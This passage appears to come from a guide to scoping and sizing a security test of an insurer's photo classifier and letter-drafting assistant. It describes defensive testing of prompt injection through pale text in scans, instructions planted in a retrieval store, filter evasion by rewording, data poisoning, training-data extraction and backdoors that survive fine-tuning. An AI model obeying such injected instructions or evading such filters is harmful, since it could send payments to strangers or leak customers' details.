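Given these numbers, the insurer should spend most of its inspection hours on the records that outsiders could have influenced. These include photos from customers with many claims, clusters of nearly identical photos, and labels that disagree with those on similar photos. The testers can also retrain the classifier without a suspect source and compare its predictions with the original's. If one retraining takes 60 GPU-hours, checking five sources uses 300 of the 768 hours, so the plan has to name the sources in advance. Researchers have tested automatic methods for finding poisoned records mainly in academic settings, and NCSC suggests relying on them only when an owner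 cannot get more trustworthy data.

### Testing whether training records leak

To score a membership inference attack, the testers need to know which records the model was trained on. They could take 1,000 letters from the fine-tuning set and 1,000 comparable letters that the insurer kept out of training, then measure how often the attack correctly identifies which set a letter came from. Many attacks exploit the fact that a model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on than to new text. Both sets of letters have to come from the same period. If the training letters date from 2022 and the others from 2026, the attack can succeed by detecting the year alone.

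Suppose the attack is tested on 1,000 training letters and 1,000 other letters. It labels 110 as training letters and is right about 100 of them. Its overall accuracy is (100 + 990) / 2,000 = 54.5%, only slightly better than guessing, but it is right about 91% of the letters it labels as training letters. The plan should therefore require the assessment to report the share of training letters that the attack finds at a fixed, low false positive rate. In this example, the attack finds 10% of the training letters while mislabelling 1% of the others. A real attacker may be right less often. If only one candidate letter in ten came from the training set, the same attack would be right about roughly 53% of the letters it labels as training letters.

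In a data extraction test, the testers give the assistant the first half of a training letter and see whether it supplies the rest. Insurance letters are full of stock phrases that the assistant could guess, so the testers repeat the test on letters that were not in the training data and compare the results. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a study in which attackers could extract gigabytes of training data from a range of models, including ChatGPT.

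With the training code, the testers can run a cleaner test by adding invented customers with random ten-digit account numbers to a copy of the fine-tuning set, training the model on it and trying to extract the numbers. The model is very unlikely to produce such a number by chance, so recovering even one is strong evidence of memorisation, and no real customer's details leak.

Property inference is harder to test. An attacker might want to know what share of claims the insurer rejects. To measure that risk, the testers would normally train several models on datasets with different rejection rates. The insurer could reasonably exclude this test, as long as the plan gives its cost as the reason.

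### Sampling production data

Photos from one claim resemble each other, so the testers should sample whole claims. They should draw the claims from a full year because hail and floods are seasonal. The sample should also include uploads that failed or timed out, since an attacker may have caused them.

A simple random sample can leave too few cases of an unusual kind, so testers may deliberately draw more of them. Suppose 5% of letters arrive as scans, and the testers draw 300 scans and 700 typed letters. If the assistant mishandles 10% of scans and 2% of typed letters, the raw error rate in the sample is 4.4%. The figure to compare with the pass mark is 2.4%, the error rate weighted by how often each kind arrives.

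Altered photos are a harder problem because only 1% of the insurer's photos are altered, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 10. The insurer's records can supply more, but only forgeries that somebody caught, since the rest are mixed in with honest claims. The known forgeries are the ones that were easiest to catch, so the testers also have to make new ones.

Assessors should check the logs before sampling from them. If the portal compresses each photo before storing it, the stored copy may have lost traces of editing that were present in the classifier's input. If the log keeps only the part of a letter that the assistant processed, assessors cannot tell what was in the rest. The scope should state what each log holds, how long the insurer keeps it and who can alter it.

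The assistant may also retrieve policy documents, earlier letters and notes from the claim file. These are production data too, and each source needs an entry stating who can write to it. A claimant could put an instruction in a harmless letter in March and have the assistant retrieve it with his real claim in June. Testers who examine only incoming letters would miss this attack. They should work from a dated copy of the document store so that two runs of the same test retrieve the same documents.

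### Drift and the path back into training

Smith and colleagues have assessors use statistical tests to check whether the training data and production data follow a similar distribution. With large samples, such tests pick up differences that don't matter. If 50% of 40,000 training photos and 51% of 40,000 production photos came from the same brand of phone, the difference would be statistically significant but probably harmless. It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and to measure the error rate separately for each kind of input.

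Suppose the classifier catches 94% of photos altered with editing software and 60% of those altered with an image generator. When generators account for 10% of forgeries, it misses 9.4% of all forgeries, which is within the insurer's limit of 10%. If generators come to account for half, the same model misses 23%. The plan should therefore state the period that its test data covers and the change that would trigger a new test.

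Production data can also change the model through retraining. Even if the classifier meets its pass mark, retraining on a year of settled claims could add 40 missed forgeries to the 39,600 honest photos. Then 0.1% of the examples labeled "genuine" would be forgeries, without any planned attack. A ring that pools 1,000 submissions could deliberately add forgeries this way. The assistant has the same weakness, because a clerk who approves an improper payment may also be adding it to the training data.

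The testers can examine this path by sending a marked claim through a copy of the system and noting every check between the portal and the next training set. The plan should include checking whether the insurer limits how many examples one customer can contribute and whether it compares each new model with the old one before release. Version control, which NCSC recommends for datasets, lets the insurer restore an earlier version if it can tell which one was good.

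### Real, masked or synthetic data

The insurer can test with real customer data, masked data with names and numbers replaced, or synthetic data that describes no real person. The legal column uses the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as its example.

| | Realism | Privacy | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Highest, including bad scans and odd phrasing that nobody would invent | Testers and their tools see customers' details | The insurer needs a legal basis for this use, and must meet a further condition for health data |
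| Masked | High if the masking keeps what the model relies on | Better, but an unusual accident can still identify a person | The same as for real data if the insurer can still link records to people |
| Synthetic | Depends on how well the generator imitates real cases | Best for cases written from scratch; a generator trained on real letters may repeat them | None for the finished data if nobody is identifiable; training a generator on customer data needs one |

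Masking personal data can invalidate a test. If the insurer blurs number plates to protect its customers, a classifier that looks for altered photos may flag every blurred one. Before relying on a masked set, the testers should run a few hundred photos through the classifier with and without masking and compare the results. In letters, a made-up account number in a valid format works better than a row of crosses, because the assistant has to be able to draft a payment to it.

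NCSC warns that generative models used to produce synthetic data can amplify statistical patterns in the original data, and that game engines can add characteristics of their own. Rendered images of cars might therefore reflect the renderer more than the insurer's customers' cars.

The insurer can choose between real and invented data for each test. False alarms on honest photos depend on small details of real pictures, so the insurer should measure them on real photos if it has a legal basis and can protect the data during testing. Invented customers are better for testing whether the assistant reveals personal details, because a successful attack then harms nobody.

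### When a supplier will not disclose its training data

The insurer can examine its own 20,000 letters, but the supplier may refuse to say what trained the base model. Smith and colleagues classify undisclosed data as high risk and ask assessors to report what they could not assess and what risk that adds. The plan can do this before testing starts, in words like these:

> The supplier declined to disclose the base model's training data but provided the data's cutoff date and a signed model file. The testers will examine the insurer's fine-tuning letters and the assistant's behaviour, but the results will not show whether anyone poisoned the base model.

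Without the training data, the insurer can't conclude that the base model has no backdoor, that its supplier had the right to use the data, or that the data didn't include a given customer's details. It also can't rule out that the data included published test cases, though it can avoid this problem by writing new cases after the data's cutoff date. Measured attack success rates remain valid for the cases tested, and the testers can still compare two versions of the assistant on the same cases.

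Fine-tuning on clean letters may not remove a backdoor. In the length-trigger research, according to Help Net Security, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. Even if a supplier or developer says that fine-tuning has removed any problem, the insurer should ask the supplier how it controls its data sources and looks for poisoning, and ask again for each new version. The insurer should ask the same about any model file that a contractor has already fine-tuned, because *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned model files as well as poisoned datasets as routes to running malicious code. If the supplier answers only in general terms, the plan should record the answer as an unverified statement and leave the exclusion in place.

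## Scope: model documentation and deployment infrastructure

The supplier's statement about its training data is one of many documented claims the testers will receive. Assessors generally have only documentation to work from before they work with a system directly, according to *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Artificial Intelligence Components* (Smith, 2023). The insurer's testers will therefore first learn about both models from people who built or sold them. The plan should list the documents to request, the claim each one supports and a test that could disprove it.

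### Documents and the tests that could contradict them

A model card is a short description of a model's purpose, training, performance and limits. The cards for starting models like the classifier's vary widely. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers nearly two million models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing them. Only 67% of the models had a card, and half of the cards had about 238 words or fewer.

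*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared the model cards of 500 models with their measured performance and found only a weak link between a card's completeness and the model's performance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that major changes to a model rarely lead to updated documentation. Most of these figures concern public models, so a paid supplier's documents may be better, but the insurer has no reason to assume so.

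| Request | A claim it might support | A test that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The classifier judges 98% of ordinary photos correctly | Run it on recent photos from the insurer's own claims |
| Data description | The fine-tuning letters date from 2021 to 2024 | Trace a sample back to dated claim files |
| Architecture diagram | Letters reach the assistant only through the portal | Send one by e-mail and one by post, and see where they go |
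| Training record | The model in use came from the training run of 3 March | Compare the hash in the record with the hash of the file in use |
| Component inventory | The model server runs 41 named software libraries | List the libraries that the server actually loads |
| Known failures | Developers fixed the misreading of handwritten amounts in May | Repeat the cases that used to fail |
| Earlier test reports | The assistant resisted all 100 injected letters | Rerun some of the letters, then reword them |

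Suppose the classifier is right on 470 of 500 recent photos, or 94%. If its accuracy were 98%, the testers would expect about 10 errors, and 30 would be very unlikely by chance. The developers may have reported honestly but tested on sharper photos. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and results in independent deployments. It also cites evidence that cards are weak on limitations and evaluation procedures, the two parts a tester needs most.

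A missing or outdated document is a finding, and the testers should report it with its consequence. A finding might read, "The latest test report covers version 3 of the assistant, but version 5 is in use. The insurer has no evidence of how version 5 handles injected instructions." Without a training record, the insurer couldn't tell a tampered model file from the one its developers made, though the missing record doesn't show that the classifier is weak. The plan should set a delivery date for the documents that falls before the first day of testing, so that the testers don't spend the 10 days waiting for them.

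### What a component inventory adds

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials also covers models and datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) distinguishes this machine-readable record of supply-chain information from a model card, which mainly describes a model's behaviour and intended use.

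In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a voluntary list of minimum contents for an inventory of an AI system (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The list has seven groups of entries: the inventory itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. The data flow entry is especially useful in planning because it covers where data enters and leaves the system and which outside services the system calls. Another entry records whether the author compiled the inventory before or after the software was built. This matters because an inventory compiled from source code may omit something running on the server.

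The insurer should add entries for how much the assistant may decide for itself and for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives with every request. The working group considered including the first but left it out, and its list has no separate entry for the second. Both matter for an assistant that can draft payments.

Some of the official entries are also vague. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* quotes Allan Friedman, who led work on software inventories at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, until July 2025. He liked much of the list but found many of its groups "hard to measure or even hard to define". An entry such as "input filters: yes" gives the testers little to check, so the plan should ask for file names, versions and settings. The AI entries supplement the ordinary software entries, and the current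 US guidance on those is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group adds that an inventory is not enough by itself, because somebody has to compare it with published vulnerabilities.

### Following one claim letter

Suppose a claimant uploads a scanned letter about a dented door, with an instruction in pale grey type at the bottom. The insurer sends scans to an outside supplier's text-recognition model, which returns plain text. The assistant then receives the instruction in the same form as the rest of the letter, with no indication that a person would have missed it.

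A search program adds policy documents and earlier letters from the retrieval store. The model server, which runs the assistant, combines them with the letter and the system prompt. Filters check the model's input and output for suspicious text. If the assistant calls the payment tool, the tool's permissions determine which accounts and amounts it can enter. A clerk then receives the draft, and the logs record each step.

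| Point | Asset and owner | Possible attack | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Portal; web team | A file that takes over the program opening it | Conventional: malformed and oversized files |
| Preprocessing | Text-recognition service; its supplier | Text that people overlook but the service reads | Model-specific: scans with pale, tiny or hidden type |
| Retrieval store | Policies and old letters; claims department | An instruction planted months earlier | Conventional: who can write to the store. Model-specific: plant a marked letter and try to get the assistant to act on it |
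| System prompt | Instruction file; assistant's developers | An employee weakens it, or a claimant extracts it | Conventional: editing rights. Model-specific: letters that ask for its text |
| Model server | Model file and settings; IT operations | Someone swaps the file, or a letter ties up the server | Conventional: access rights and hashes. Model-specific: letters that provoke very long answers |
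| Filters | Detection rules; security team | Misspelling or translation gets past them | Model-specific: one instruction in 20 wordings |
| Tool permissions | Payment tool's account; finance IT | The assistant enters a stranger's account | Conventional: call the tool directly with forbidden values |
| Payment draft | Draft record; claims department | Someone changes the account after approval | Conventional: edit an approved draft |
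| Logs | Event records; security team | Text in a letter forges an entry, or an employee deletes one | Conventional: forged line breaks and deletion rights |

Testers should check the row on tool permissions early. If the tool rejects payments to any account that isn't already on the policy, instructions injected through a letter cannot cause a payment to a stranger, however the assistant responds. Testers can check that limit in an hour without running the model. They should also check whether a claimant can first add a new account to the policy through the portal, which would defeat the limit.

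The plan needs to name an owner for every point, partly because the testers will need that person's permission. Naming owners can also reveal problems before testing begins, such as two departments each believing that the other runs the filters.

### What a test of the model alone misses

In the Sandia method, Smith and colleagues treat a model as one component of a larger system and divide the assessment into the supporting infrastructure, the model's performance, and attacks on the model. They point out that an attacker could replace the saved model file, change a setting, or alter the data on its way to the model, and so may not need a cleverly designed input.

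Suppose the classifier gives each photo a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the insurer queries every claim with a score above 0.5. Of the altered photos, 92% score above 0.5 and 55% score above 0.9. If someone raises the deployed threshold to 0.9, the share of altered photos that get through rises from 8% to 45%. A team that tests the model file on its own computers, at the documented threshold, will still measure 8% and report that the classifier meets its 10% pass mark.

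Components can also interact in ways that separate tests don't reveal. Suppose the assistant alone drafts an improper payment for 7% of injected letters, and the filters alone block 80% of the letters. If the two fail independently, 1.4% of the letters would succeed (7% × 20%), but the rate could be as high as 7% if the filters miss the same wordings that fool the assistant. The testers therefore have to send the letters through both together. Smith and colleagues likewise ask assessors to confirm that a model performs consistently in isolation and in the full system.

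The paper rates the other system components and the operating environment as critical for examining the infrastructure, but of low importance for measuring performance or attacking the model. A team that only attacks the model could therefore finish without noticing that it never had access to the rest of the system. The paper offers its method as a starting point and doesn't compare the method's results with those of model-only testing, so the argument for it relies on examples like the threshold.

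Conventional security tools describe a system's infrastructure but not what each part does for the model. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) list 15 assets of a working system, from raw data storage to performance monitoring. They observe that an existing tool for mapping attack routes describes a computer by its software, services, file permissions and network connections. The tool would treat two unprotected files on one server alike, even if only one held the labels for the classifier's next training run.

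The US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) explains how to combine the two kinds of evidence. It separates the model from the infrastructure layer, which hosts the model and provides computing power and security monitoring. The infrastructure has a formal boundary and needs authorization before it operates. A model needs no authorization of its own, but its source, training background, scan results and test results go into the infrastructure's security file. Systems outside the boundary need a written agreement before they exchange data with the infrastructure. The insurer could draw its boundary around the portal, retrieval store, model server and payment tool, leaving the text-recognition service and the bank outside.

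DoD also requires a new test of the model after administrators fix serious flaws in the infrastructure. For example, a security update might replace the program that shrinks photos before classification, and a slightly different method could erase traces of editing. If the insurer installs such an update on day 3, its photo results from days 1 and 2 may no longer apply. The plan should state which fixes can wait until testing ends and reserve time to repeat tests after the others.

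The insurer shouldn't copy everything in the guide. Under the guide, adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization, though the responsible official can decide otherwise. But replacing the assistant's model would change the component that reads hostile letters, so the old attack success rate would no longer apply. The approval steps may also be out of date. The department, by then using the name Department of War, announced a new approach to cyber risk on 24 September 2025. Pomerleau reports in *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* that the new approach replaces the framework on which those steps rest. The advice on boundaries and retesting doesn't depend on that framework.

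### Fixing the version under test

If the insurer has the model file, the testers can record its hash before and after every run. Even if the hashes match, the assistant could behave differently because somebody edited the system prompt, filters or randomness setting. Each of these needs its own hash or recorded value. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends combining model hashes with configuration details and data provenance to judge whether two models are equivalent. A different hash doesn't always mean different behaviour, because saving the same parameters in another format changes the hash too.

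When a model runs on a supplier's computers, the insurer has no file to hash, so under the G7 list, the inventory's author enters "unknown". The plan can instead specify a dated model identifier, such as "reader-2026-05-14", because an undated name like "reader-latest" may later refer to a different model. The insurer still has to trust the supplier not to change the model behind a dated name, so the testers should send the same 50 scans every morning and compare the answers. If a change affects 5% of scans, there is about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) that at least one of the 50 will show it. The testers should send the set twice on the first day to learn how much the answers vary when the model hasn't changed.

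Working systems may also run two versions at once. Bitton and colleagues describe online validation, in which a new model handles a small share of real traffic so that its owner can compare it with the old one. If 10% of requests go to a new assistant, about 20 of the 200 test letters will reach the wrong version. The testers should switch off the trial or log which model answered each letter.

### How a staging copy differs from the live system

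Most attacks should run on a staging copy, a separate installation that can't make real payments. Smith and colleagues suggest building one with containers, which package a program with the software it needs, so that assessors can change the code without damaging the live system. Containers reproduce software well, but they don't reproduce the live system's data, traffic and accounts.

These differences can make the system look more or less secure than it is. Suppose the assistant retrieves the five documents most similar to each letter. A planted letter has little competition in a staging store of 500 documents but may never reach the top five in a live store of two million, so the staging test would exaggerate the danger. If the staging copy skips the step that shrinks photos, the photos keep traces of editing that would be lost in live use, and the test makes the classifier look too strong.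 The plan should list each known difference and its likely effect on the result.

Some differences between a staging copy and the live system make a risk impossible to test. Bitton and colleagues contrast research setups, where a data scientist runs each step by hand on a fixed dataset, with production systems that take in live data and retrain automatically. If the staging copy is built like a research setup, testers cannot use it to check whether a forged photo would enter the next training set. They can at least compare the two systems' hashes, settings and permissions, which requires only read access to the live one.

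### Testing through a supplier's interface

The insurer can send scans to the text-recognition supplier and receive text with a confidence score for each word. The testers can measure how much hidden text the service reads, whether its answers change from day to day, and what the assistant does when the service is unavailable. They can also check whether the insurer's access key works from an outside network. If they use the confidence scores to design better attacks, they should report those results separately, because a claimant never sees the scores.

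They cannot inspect the model's parameters or tell the model apart from any filters around it. If a suspicious line disappears from the returned text, the model may have missed it or a filter may have removed it. The supplier could later weaken the filter without changing the model's name.

The same limits would apply to the assistant if the insurer rented a language model instead of running its own. The testers could still send every injected letter and measure the attack success rate. But without the parameters, they would find effective wordings more slowly, so a low rate would be weaker evidence of safety. The supplier's test reports can help if they state the version, the attack budget and the cases used, and the insurer can then repeat a sample.

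### The insurer's scope table

The table lists what the testers will examine and what they will leave out. Each reason given should be specific enough to challenge, so "not enough time" should include a number of hours.

| Part, and how the plan fixes its version | Examined | Left out, and why | Risk left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: hashes of the model file, threshold and photo-shrinking program | Altered photos sent through the staging portal; copying with 1,000 submissions | Copying with more submissions, which exceeds the ring's assumed budget | A larger or more patient ring |
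| Assistant: hashes of the model file, system prompt and filters | Injected letters sent through every step | The base model's training data, which the supplier won't disclose | A backdoor with a trigger that no tester guesses |
| Text-recognition service: dated identifier and 50 daily scans | Scans with hidden type | The supplier's servers and model file, to which the contract gives no access | An intruder at the supplier alters or copies letters |
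| Retrieval store: dated copy | Planted letters; writing rights | Documents added since the copy, because they would make runs differ | An instruction planted since then |
| Payment tool: hash of its settings | Forbidden accounts and amounts, on staging only | The bank's system, which the insurer doesn't control | Someone alters a payment after it leaves the insurer |
| Clerks' approval: current screen and written procedure | Whether the screen shows a changed account clearly | The clerks' vigilance, because bad drafts are too rare to observe in 10 days | Clerks miss more than the assumed one in ten |
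| Live system: daily hashes | Settings and permissions, with read access only | Attacks, because one could produce a real payment | Faults that appear only with live traffic or accounts |
| Office network and staff accounts: versions recorded by the penetration testers | Nothing | Everything, because a separate team will test them in November | An intruder uses an administrator's account to reach the models |

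The planner should also look for attacks that fall under several exclusions at once. For example, an intruder could take over an administrator's account and swap the live classifier. Nobody will test that route until November, and the testers aren't allowed to attack the live system. The daily hashes would reveal the swap within a day, as long as the testers keep the reference values where the administrator can't edit them.

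## How many test cases are enough

Of the 200 injected letters, 14 (7%) produced improper drafts. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 11%, so 200 letters were too few to show whether the assistant was above or below a limit of 5% or 10%, even one agreed beforehand.

### Working back from the decision

The planner can avoid this by deciding first how precise the answer has to be. For n independent cases and a failure rate p, the usual 95% confidence interval is the measured rate plus or minus

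1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If testers repeated the whole test many times with fresh cases, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate. Rearranging the formula gives the number of cases needed for a margin E:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E².

If the classifier misses about 10% of altered photos and the insurer wants to know the rate to within 3 percentage points, the testers need 385 altered photos (n = 3.8416 × 0.09/0.0009 = 384.2, rounded up). Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 1,540.

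If only the measured rate has to meet the 10% limit, a classifier that really misses 12% will pass about a third of the time with 100 photos and about one time in eight with 400. The insurer could instead require the upper end of the interval to meet the limit. Lucky passes then become rare, but a classifier has to be clearly better than the limit to pass, and the testers need more cases the closer it is. If p₀ is the pass mark and p₁ is the rate the developers expect, the number is roughly

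n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]².

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a system that is exactly at the pass mark to 5%. It replaces 1.96 because only errors in the system's favour matter here. The 0.84 gives a system at p₁ an 80% chance of passing. For the insurer's pass marks, the formula gives:

| Pass mark | Rate the developers expect | Independent cases |
|---|---|---|
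| Misses at most 10% of altered photos | 6% | 300 |
| The same | 8% | 1,300 |
| Flags at most 2% of honest photos | 1% | 990 |
| Improper draft in at most 5% of simulated claims | 2% | 250 |
| Mishandles at most 5% of ordinary letters | 3% | 630 |

If the developers expect the classifier to miss 8% of altered photos, the insurer might do better to spend the money improving it than to spend it on 1,300 forgeries.

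### When failures are rare

The interval formula assumes that results scatter around the true rate in a symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few failures. With 2 failures in 100 cases, the formula gives a range from −0.7% to 4.7%. With no failures, it gives a range of zero width, as if the testers had proved that the system never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs from 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 failures in 100. The range for the 200 letters above is also a Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too cautious. The insurer may still prefer it for pass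 marks, since wrongly releasing an assistant that drafts payments would probably cost more than testing it again.

For a test with no failures, the calculation is simple. A system with failure rate p gets through n independent cases without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. No failures in 300 cases therefore bounds the rate at about 1%, and 59 clean cases bound it at 5%. The plan can also allow a few failures in exchange for a larger set:

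| Rate to rule out with 95% confidence | No failures | At most 1 | At most 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 cases | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The smallest set is often a poor choice. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance (0.99⁵⁹) of getting through 59 cases without a failure. Allowing up to three failures in 153 cases also rules out a 5% failure rate, and the same assistant would pass about 93% of the time.

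The testers have to choose the column before they start. If they run 59 cases, see one failure and then add 34 more cases in the hope of finishing with one failure in 93, an assistant with a true failure rate of 5% gets two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

The insurer's fourth pass mark allows no confirmed disclosure of another customer's details. If 300 test claims produced no disclosures, the true rate could still be 1%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 claims without a disclosure. The plan should therefore treat this pass mark as a rule that any confirmed disclosure blocks release. Checking whether the assistant can open other customers' files at all would give much better evidence than these test claims that disclosures are unlikely.

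### Comparing two versions

After a failed test, the developers may produce a new assistant and claim that it has halved the attack success rate from 10% to 5%. Both measurements are uncertain, so the testers need more cases than they would for one version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

This comes to 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475)/0.0025, or about 430 letters for each version. The test then has 80% power, meaning it would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. With only 100 letters for each version, it would detect the fall about 27% of the time, and the insurer might abandon a useful fix because the difference was not statistically significant.

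The testers often need fewer letters if they send the same ones to both versions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between two models' scores on each question, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. If 7% of all the letters succeed against only the old assistant and 2% succeed against only the new one, the calculation becomes 7.85 × (0.09 − 0.0025)/0.0025, or about 275 letters. The reduction depends on how often the versions agree, which the testers can estimate from a small trial.

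The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates how many test cases are needed to detect a given difference. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters if the developers test ten candidate fixes and report only the best.

### Variants of one scenario

All these numbers depend on the cases being independent, but people who write test letters rarely write independent ones. They write one scenario, such as a flooded kitchen with an instruction hidden in the plumber's invoice, then change the names, amounts and wording. If the assistant resists one variant, it will probably resist the others.

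Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variants of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. At ρ = 0, a variant is as informative as a new scenario, and at ρ = 1, it adds nothing. With 10 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. A set of 1,000 prompts then has an effective sample size of 1,000/5.5, or about 182. At a 10% failure rate, the margin grows from 1.9 points to 4.4.

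More variants barely help. At a correlation of 0.5, a scenario can never count for more than two independent cases (1/ρ), however many variants the testers write. For an effective sample size of 385, they would need:

| Variants of each scenario | Scenarios | Prompts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 2 | 289 | 578 |
| 5 | 231 | 1,155 |
| 10 | 212 | 2,120 |

Similarity between test cases also makes a result with no failures look stronger than it is. If 60 prompts produce no failures but are six variants each of 10 scenarios, they count for about 17 independent cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 16%, but a tester who counted all 60 would report 5%.

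The correlation is hard to know. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured it on two public tests of language models. It was 0.74 for school mathematics problems generated from shared templates, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Injected letters generated from templates are probably closer to the mathematics problems.

Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and recorded how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had 10 variants of each of 10 templates. In the second case, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

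The design effect alone predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8, but the measured factor was about 3.5. The set of 100 templates had used up much of the available supply, so its score varied less than the formula assumes. On problems that Qiu had kept out of the estimate, the prediction corrected for this was 3.49 and the measured factor was 3.52. The insurer needs the same correction if it draws a large share of a small collection of scenarios.

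Analysts can also adjust for related questions after the test. When Miller did this for a reading test with several questions on each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. However, the adjustment needs many groups. Qiu took 40 programming tasks from a single project and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects. With only one project to resample, the 95% interval practically never contained the true score. The planner therefore has to get the correlation from earlier results or from a pilot with several variants of each of at least 15 scenarios. Predictions from pilots with only six source questions ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. The correlation also differs between models, so the insurer should recalculate it when the assistant changes.

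### New scenarios or repeated runs

The testers can also send exactly the same letter several times. This shows how reliably that letter works but says nothing about other letters. If the testers run each of n scenarios K times, the variance of the average result is

(V_between + V_within/K)/n,

where V_between measures how much the chance of success differs from one scenario to another, and V_within measures how much results vary between runs of the same scenario. Extra runs reduce only the second part.

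Miller gives an example where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs of the same question is 1/6. Running every question twice instead of once reduces the total variance by a third, and running each six times reduces it by five ninths, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. With the same figures, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for one run of each of 1,000 letters, and 3.2 points for 10 runs of each of 100 letters. The insurer should therefore prefer new scenarios to repeated runs as long as its testers can write good scenarios.

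The right balance between adding questions and repeating runs depends on the task. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary of a 2026 report from the US standards institute, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, but the questions differed less in difficulty. Adding questions would therefore help more with the tables, and repeating runs would help more with the fallacies. A pilot can show which of the two sets the insurer's letters resemble.

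The insurer's pass mark on letters concerns the most successful wording, so repeated runs are essential. Once the testers have found that wording, they should use it in all 250 simulated claims, with different policies and kinds of damage. Each claim counts once, however many of its five copies work.

Miller advises against turning down the model's randomness setting so that every run gives the same answer. The testers would be examining a system that the insurer doesn't use, and the results might not become more precise. In one of his examples, removing the randomness turns a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one that it always gets right, and the variance between questions triples.

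Graders also vary in their judgments, so two clerks may disagree about whether a draft with the right amount but the wrong reference is improper. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary* (2024) offers a method for estimating how many items, and how many responses per item, are needed to compare two models reproducibly.

### Rare cases and held-back cases

A sample that matches the usual mix of claims contains few of the cases that cost the most. If 2% of altered photos support very large claims, a test set of 400 altered photos would include about eight of them. Even if the classifier caught all eight, its miss rate on very large claims could be as high as 31%. The plan should therefore divide the test set into strata (groups with their own sample sizes) and include at least 59 very large claims if the insurer wants to rule out a miss rate of 5%.

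Testers can use the cost of a miss in each group to decide how to split the test set. Suppose large claims are 2% of all claims, missing one costs 20 times as much as missing any other claim, and the classifier misses both kinds equally often. Large claims then account for 0.02 × 20/(0.02 × 20 + 0.98) = 29% of the loss. To estimate the total loss as precisely as possible, the testers should also make them 29% of the test set, or about 116 of the 400 photos. They then have to reweight the results to match the real mix of claims, as with the scanned letters.

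Fixing the mix also makes results vary less from one test to the next. In Qiu's trial with a mathematics test, each draw took all its questions from 12 of 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and the mix changed each time. Nominal 95% intervals then contained the true score only 58% of the time, compared with 99% when the mix was fixed.

Besides checking that no test case appears in the training data, the testers have to keep some cases away from everyone who adjusts the attack or the system. If they refine an injected instruction on the same claims they use for the final result, the measured success rate will be higher than it would be on new claims. It will be too low if developers adjust the filters after reading the test letters.

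*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends three separate sets of test items. Evaluators explore with two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The network, whose members are nine countries and the EU, wrote this for people trying to get the best performance from a model. An attacker refining a letter does much the same thing, so the principle applies to security assessments too.

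The percentages suit the insurer less well. With 400 scenarios, they would leave 80 to 120 for the final result, and at a 10% failure rate the margin of error would be between 5 and 7 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. The insurer should calculate the size of the final set first and tune on any other scenarios its testers can write.

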